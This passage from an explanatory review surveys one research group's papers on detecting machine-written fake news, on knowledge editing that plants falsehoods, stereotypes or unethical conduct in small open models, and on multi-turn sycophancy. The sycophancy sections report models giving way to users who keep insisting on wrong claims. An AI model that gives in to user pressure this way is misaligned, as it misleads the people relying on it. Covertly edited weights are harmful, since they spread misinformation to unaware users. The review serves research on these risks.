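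| Task absent from training | Ordinary BERT | DeBERTa, a newer model of the same kind | BERT with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 54.8% | 18.7% | 59.1% |
| Rewriting | 68.9% | 78.9% | 70.8% |
| Expansion | 54.1% | 38.1% | 59.7% |

The method improved on ordinary BERT every time, by two to six points, though DeBERTa did best on rewriting. An accuracy of 60% to 70% might help an investigator look for patterns across many texts, but it is far too low to justify accusing anyone over a single article. The classifier also has to attribute every text to ChatGPT, Llama 2 or Vicuna, even one written by a newer model.

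Honest journalists also use language models, so knowing that a machine wrote an article does not show whether it is false. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem using both true and fake machine-written news. Shu wrote the paper with Min Gao's group, and it appeared at the 2026 Web Conference.

The idea is to give a language model an article with an instruction to rewrite it as fake news, and then to measure how strongly the model expects each word of the original. If the model gives word wᵢ the probability p(wᵢ), the average surprise over N words is:

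(1/N) Σ −log p(wᵢ)

A word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. Fake articles tended to have lower averages than true ones, so the model generally gave their words higher probabilities under that instruction. Wang and colleagues call this difference a linguistic fingerprint.

Their detector, LIFE, first uses BERT to find the ten sentences whose removal would most change BERT's prediction. Llama 2 then computes the word probabilities for those sentences, and a small neural network classifies the resulting sequence. The table compares LIFE's accuracy with that of dEFEND, run without reader comments, and with that of the best of the ten rival detectors.

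| Test collection | Articles | dEFEND without comments | Best rival | LIFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact++ | 229 | 68.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| GossipCop++ | 8,253 | 80.2% | 90.8% | 93.7% |
| VLFPN (human and machine text) | 775 | 66.2% | 87.9% | 89.0% |

With a fifth of each collection used for testing, LIFE's lead is less than one article on PolitiFact++ and about two on VLFPN. Its lead of nearly 50 articles on GossipCop++ is much more convincing, but that collection derives from FakeNewsNet's celebrity stories, so differences between the original sources may have survived the rewording. Wang and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.926 for VLFPN, which cannot be right, because the maximum is roughly 0.90 at 89% accuracy when about half the articles are fake.

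LIFE still performed well when the instructions changed. Six kinds of deliberate generation from Chen and Shu's study changed its F1 score on GossipCop++ by no more than about one point. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to imitate real news, LIFE scored 0.901, against 0.885 for the strongest competing method.

It also reached 92% to 95% accuracy on news from three other models, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Llama 2. The team appears to have retrained it for each model, so these results do not show that a detector trained on one model's fake news can detect another's. All the generators in the main tests date from 2023 or earlier.

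## Model editing, sycophancy and public statements on AI safety

Since 2024, Shu's group has also studied what happens when someone edits a language model. Knowledge editing is the kind of model editing that changes a single fact. For example, an older model may name Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, although Jakub Pachocki succeeded him in 2024. The edit replaces the triple (OpenAI, chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) with (OpenAI, chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki). A good edit changes the answer however the user words the question, and leaves other answers, such as who runs the company, unchanged.

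Three methods recur in the group's papers. ROME finds where the model stores a fact and rewrites it there. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the new fact, usually within narrow limits. In-context editing leaves the model unchanged and puts the new fact in the text before the question. This is editing only in a loose sense, since the effect lasts only while that text is present.

### Planting falsehoods and bias

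In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked whether these methods could make a model spread falsehoods or prejudice. The paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2026. The researchers tested the three methods on five open models, using commonsense falsehoods (such as that vaccines contain microchips) and specialist ones full of technical terms. They then asked each edited model about the planted claim directly, with the question reworded, and with another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for vaccines.

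After a ROME edit, Llama3-8b gave the planted commonsense falsehood for 90% of direct questions, compared with 1% before. For specialist falsehoods the figure was 52%. That gap is unusually large. In 6 of the 15 combinations of model and method, specialist falsehoods actually took better than commonsense ones on direct questions. These are the averages over the five models:

| Method | Direct question, commonsense | Direct question, specialist | Other name for the subject, commonsense | Other name for the subject, specialist |
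|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 74% | 65% | 50% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning | 60% | 51% | 49% | 32% |
| In-context editing | 92% | 89% | 85% | 53% |

The difference was much clearer when the question used another name. Commonsense falsehoods then did better in all 15 combinations, perhaps because a small model does not connect a technical term with its synonyms.

In-context editing has the highest scores but is probably the least alarming method, because the model is repeating text in its prompt. An attacker would have to control the text that accompanies each user's question. The other two methods require access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which an outsider normally has only for open models. The attacker must then persuade people to use the altered copy. Chen and colleagues call sites for sharing open models a new channel for misinformation, but they did not study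 how many people would download such a copy.

The second half of the study planted a single stereotyped sentence, for example that the poor performer in a maths class is female. With ROME, Llama3-8b's rate of answers matching the planted stereotype rose from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race. All the percentages are consistent with tests of just 25 and 27 items, so they are rough. More surprisingly, one sentence about gender also raised the model's bias score for race, religion and sexual orientation. ROME and fine-tuning had much larger effects of this kind than in-context editing.

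There is another possible explanation for this spread. The test questions don't contain enough information for an answer, so "unknown" counts as unbiased and any other answer as biased. The planted sentence replaces "unknown" with "female", so it may have taught the model to guess without making it more prejudiced in general. A control edit that planted a guess with no stereotype could distinguish the two explanations. A model that guesses people's race or sex is still a problem, but a different one from the problem the paper describes.

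Chen and colleagues also argue that such edits are hard to notice. After one ROME edit that planted misinformation, Llama3-8b's score on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 62.4% to 61.1%, and its scores on three other general tests changed even less. Edits that corrected errors had similar effects, so the scores could not be used to tell harmful edits from helpful ones. This is a weak test of stealth, because a broad test would not be expected to expose one altered fact. The reported score of 99.6% on school maths problems also seems far too high for a model of this size.

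All five models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters (learned numbers), which Chen and colleagues attribute to limited computing resources. The results therefore show that editing can plant falsehoods in small open models, but not whether it can do so in larger ones.

### Correcting errors

Using knowledge editing to correct hallucinations turned out to be harder than earlier tests had suggested. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that the usual test sets do not check whether the model was wrong before editing. Llama2-7B correctly answered 37% to 61% of the questions in three such sets before it was edited, so much of a high score afterwards could come from questions it already answered correctly.

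They built a new test from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and presented it at ICLR in 2025. They turned the facts into questions, put them to three small models and kept the ones each model got wrong. The final test used about 2,000 of these questions per model, so every model scored zero before editing. The team tried seven editing methods, including the three above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, MEMIT is a relative of ROME, and GRACE keeps corrections in a separate memory.

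| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Does the model now answer the original question correctly? | GRACE and in-context editing did best. FT-M reached only about 60% on two models, after nearly 100% on the older tests. |
| Generalisation | Does it answer other questions about the same fact? | Only in-context editing helped much. GRACE made the answers worse than before. |
| Portability | Can it reason from the new fact, for instance to the new chief scientist's country of birth? | Most methods left the model worse than before, and in-context editing helped slightly. |
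| Locality | Do its answers to other questions about the subject stay the same? | On two models, fewer than 40% did, except with FT-M and in-context editing. |
| Robustness | Does it keep the correction when a user disputes it, up to ten times? | GRACE and in-context editing did badly. ROME and MEMIT held up on two models. |

No method did well on everything. The locality score is a little harsh because it counts every changed answer as a side effect, even a change from wrong to right. But a company correcting one fact about a person would not want most of the model's other answers about that person to change.

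This also bears on whether a malicious edit is hard to notice. Chen and colleagues found almost no damage on general tests, while Huang and colleagues found a lot of damage on questions close to the edited fact. These results are compatible, and they suggest that an auditor checking a particular claim should ask many related questions about it rather than rely on general tests. The job is much harder if the auditor doesn't know which fact to suspect.

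### Editing ethical behaviour

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, extended model editing from facts to behaviour. Their edits replace either the action a model chooses in a situation or its moral judgement of an action. In one scenario, a student discussing a group project can credit the others or exaggerate their own contribution. The team took 1,001 scenarios from existing collections, ranging from everyday manners to difficult dilemmas, and tested nine open models and 20 proprietary ones. This paper also appeared at AAAI in 2026.

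ROME and FT-M steered the open models effectively towards both good and bad conduct. A single edit could shift a model's answers across many other scenarios, much as one biased sentence had done in the earlier study. Judgements about justice and virtue were the easiest to change, and those about duties were the hardest.

The team could not change the weights of the proprietary models, so it used in-context editing, in which an "edit" is an instruction in the prompt. These edits were much more effective at steering models toward good conduct than toward bad. Newer models, such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, resisted harmful edits better than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o did. This is encouraging, but resistance to bad instructions reveals little about how the models would behave if someone altered their weights.

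Huang and colleagues call the models agents, though the models only answered questions about what they would do. The labels are also debatable in the hardest scenarios. In one, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak, and the dataset labels refusal as the good action, which many people would dispute. An edit that lowers "moral accuracy" on such items may only have moved the model from one defensible view to another. The results on clear cases, like the group project, are better evidence of harm.

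### Giving way in long conversations

Nobody needs to edit a model to make it abandon a correct answer. Sometimes it is enough for the user to keep disagreeing. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Most earlier tests looked for it in a single reply. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models in conversations of five turns. Shu is a co-author. The conversations followed three scenarios:

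- In 100 debates, the model had to defend a position that the researchers assigned to it. The user answered every reply with the same sentence of disagreement and gave no reasons.
- In 200 conversations, the user's question took a stereotype for granted. The user then appealed to personal experience, to other people's experience, to news or studies, and finally to human nature.
- In another 200, the question rested on a false premise, which the user went on defending with growing insistence.

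GPT-4o judged whether each reply kept to the expected position. Turn of Flip is the number of turns a model keeps that position before first abandoning it, so 5 is a perfect score. Number of Flip counts how often the model changes position. For example, a conversation scored 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, where 1 means the reply keeps the position and 0 means it doesn't, has a Turn of Flip of 2 and a Number of Flip of 3. Number of Flip can mislead by itself, because a model that abandons the position in its first reply and never returns to it has no flips, the same as a model that never abandons it.

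| Model | Turns held, debate | Changes of side, debate | Turns held, stereotypes | Turns held, false premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 2.63 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.90 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 | 2.31 | 2.98 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 4.16 | 0.44 | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 4.85 | 0.08 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 | 2.73 | 2.92 |

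Larger models generally took longer to give in, and models trained to reason before answering (o3-mini and DeepSeek-r1) took longer than their ordinary counterparts. Most of the large models hardly changed their positions in debate. They did much worse when the user's mistake was implicit, often because they failed to challenge it in the first place.

Such a failure may come from ignorance rather than sycophancy. To check, Hong and colleagues took the false premises that models had initially missed and asked the models directly whether each was true. The models correctly called 51% to 75% of them false. This suggests that they had the relevant knowledge in at least half of these cases but did not use it, while ignorance may explain up to half of the failures.

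The paper's claim that alignment training makes sycophancy worse is less well supported. The versions without that training held out longer in five of six pairs on stereotypes, but in only two of six on false premises. Those versions also needed sample conversations in their prompts to hold a dialogue, and some of the samples showed an assistant correcting a user's mistaken assumption, which was help the aligned versions did not get.

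The scores for false premises are also noisy. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 98% of replies in debate but 81% on false premises. One wrong verdict can change the Turn of Flip, and if GPT-4o's errors were independent, it would match the human judges on all five turns in about a third of conversations (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35).

#### Telling the model to think for itself

Hong and colleagues tried several prompts to make models firmer. In one, they told the model that it was an independent thinker who valued honesty and critical reasoning. With false premises, 9 of 11 models held out longer, but the average gain was only about 0.15 turns. In debate, 7 of the 11 gave way sooner than with an ordinary prompt, and DeepSeek-r1 fell from 4.85 turns to 3.91. An independent thinker might reasonably abandon a position that someone else assigned, but the debate test would count that as a failure.

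A different prompt did far better in debate. It gave the model the same qualities but called it Andrew and described Andrew in the third person. With this prompt, Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.83 turns to 4.02. The paper's headline figure of 63.8% is this gain of 3.19 turns divided by the maximum of five. Qwen2.5-7B was the weakest debater of the group, and o3-mini, already near the maximum, gained nothing. The prompt had no consistent effect on responses to false premises. Perhaps it mainly helps a model stay in character, which is useful in a debate but has little to do with noticing that a user is wrong.

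*FIGS* (2026), which presents another test of sycophancy, criticises the design because the user never offers a valid reason to change position, so a model that ignored all evidence could get a perfect score. This is a serious objection to using the debate score as a measure of good judgement, but less so for stereotypes and false premises, where the model should hold firm. *SPINE* (2026) addresses a different limitation by running conversations of up to 25 turns and writing each challenge in response to the model's last reply, which is probably closer to what a determined user would do.

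### Public statements

Shu gave his view on sycophancy in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, in March 2026. He had discussed jailbreaks in June 2025, in the Communications of the ACM article *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. Shu said a successful jailbreak can produce misinformation, toxic language or dangerous code, and can undermine public trust by "amplifying disinformation at scale". He also said models are especially vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns.

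The sycophancy study provides only limited support for the last point. It found that some models change their answers under repeated pressure, but it did not test jailbreaks, and the larger models barely changed their positions in debate. Producing disinformation often does not require a jailbreak. Chen and Shu had already conceded that a filter may treat a request to reword a false text as harmless.

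Shu recommended several layers of defence: rule-based filters, knowledge editing, and training on human feedback. This makes sense because an attack that gets past one layer may fail at another, though the benefit is smaller if the same trick defeats them all. He also asked organisations to share collections of attacks and adopt standard safety tests, so that everyone could make their models more robust. His own group has been more cautious about sharing. Huang and colleagues planned to give the full set of ethical scenarios only to vetted researchers, because it could help people make models behave badly.

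Shu told Communications of the ACM that, over the long term, defences will need mechanisms such as knowledge editing that "allow real-time intervention without requiring full model retraining". A developer who learned of a new jailbreak could then repair the model quickly.

That proposal is compatible with the finding that editing can do harm. Attackers and defenders can use the same method, and with a proprietary model the developer has the advantage, because outsiders cannot change the weights. The findings on reliability are harder to reconcile with the proposal. A defender needs the repair to work however the user words the request, to last when the user argues, and to leave legitimate answers intact, whereas an attacker may be satisfied if one falsehood appears in most answers. None of the seven methods in the hallucination study met all three of the defender's requirements. GRACE and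 in-context editing fixed the most errors, but their corrections gave way when users objected, which is a weakness in a defence against attacks over several turns. ROME's corrections withstood objections better on two models, but it changed too many other answers.

Those tests concerned facts, whereas a repair against jailbreaks would have to change behaviour. The ethical editing study is more relevant because it found that edits can promote good conduct, but it did not test whether an edited model resists jailbreaks. Shu's position is therefore reasonable as a direction for research, and he did say that such mechanisms "could" offer better protection. But his group's three editing papers do not show that the methods they tested were ready to be used against jailbreaks.

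Huang and colleagues call for governance and policy frameworks for the responsible use of model editing but do not propose particular rules. Shu's home page lists invitations to a Carnegie Mellon panel on AI and disinformation and a National Science Foundation workshop on safe AI in early 2025. Neither the home page nor the jailbreak article gives his view on regulation, a pause in AI development or extinction risk.
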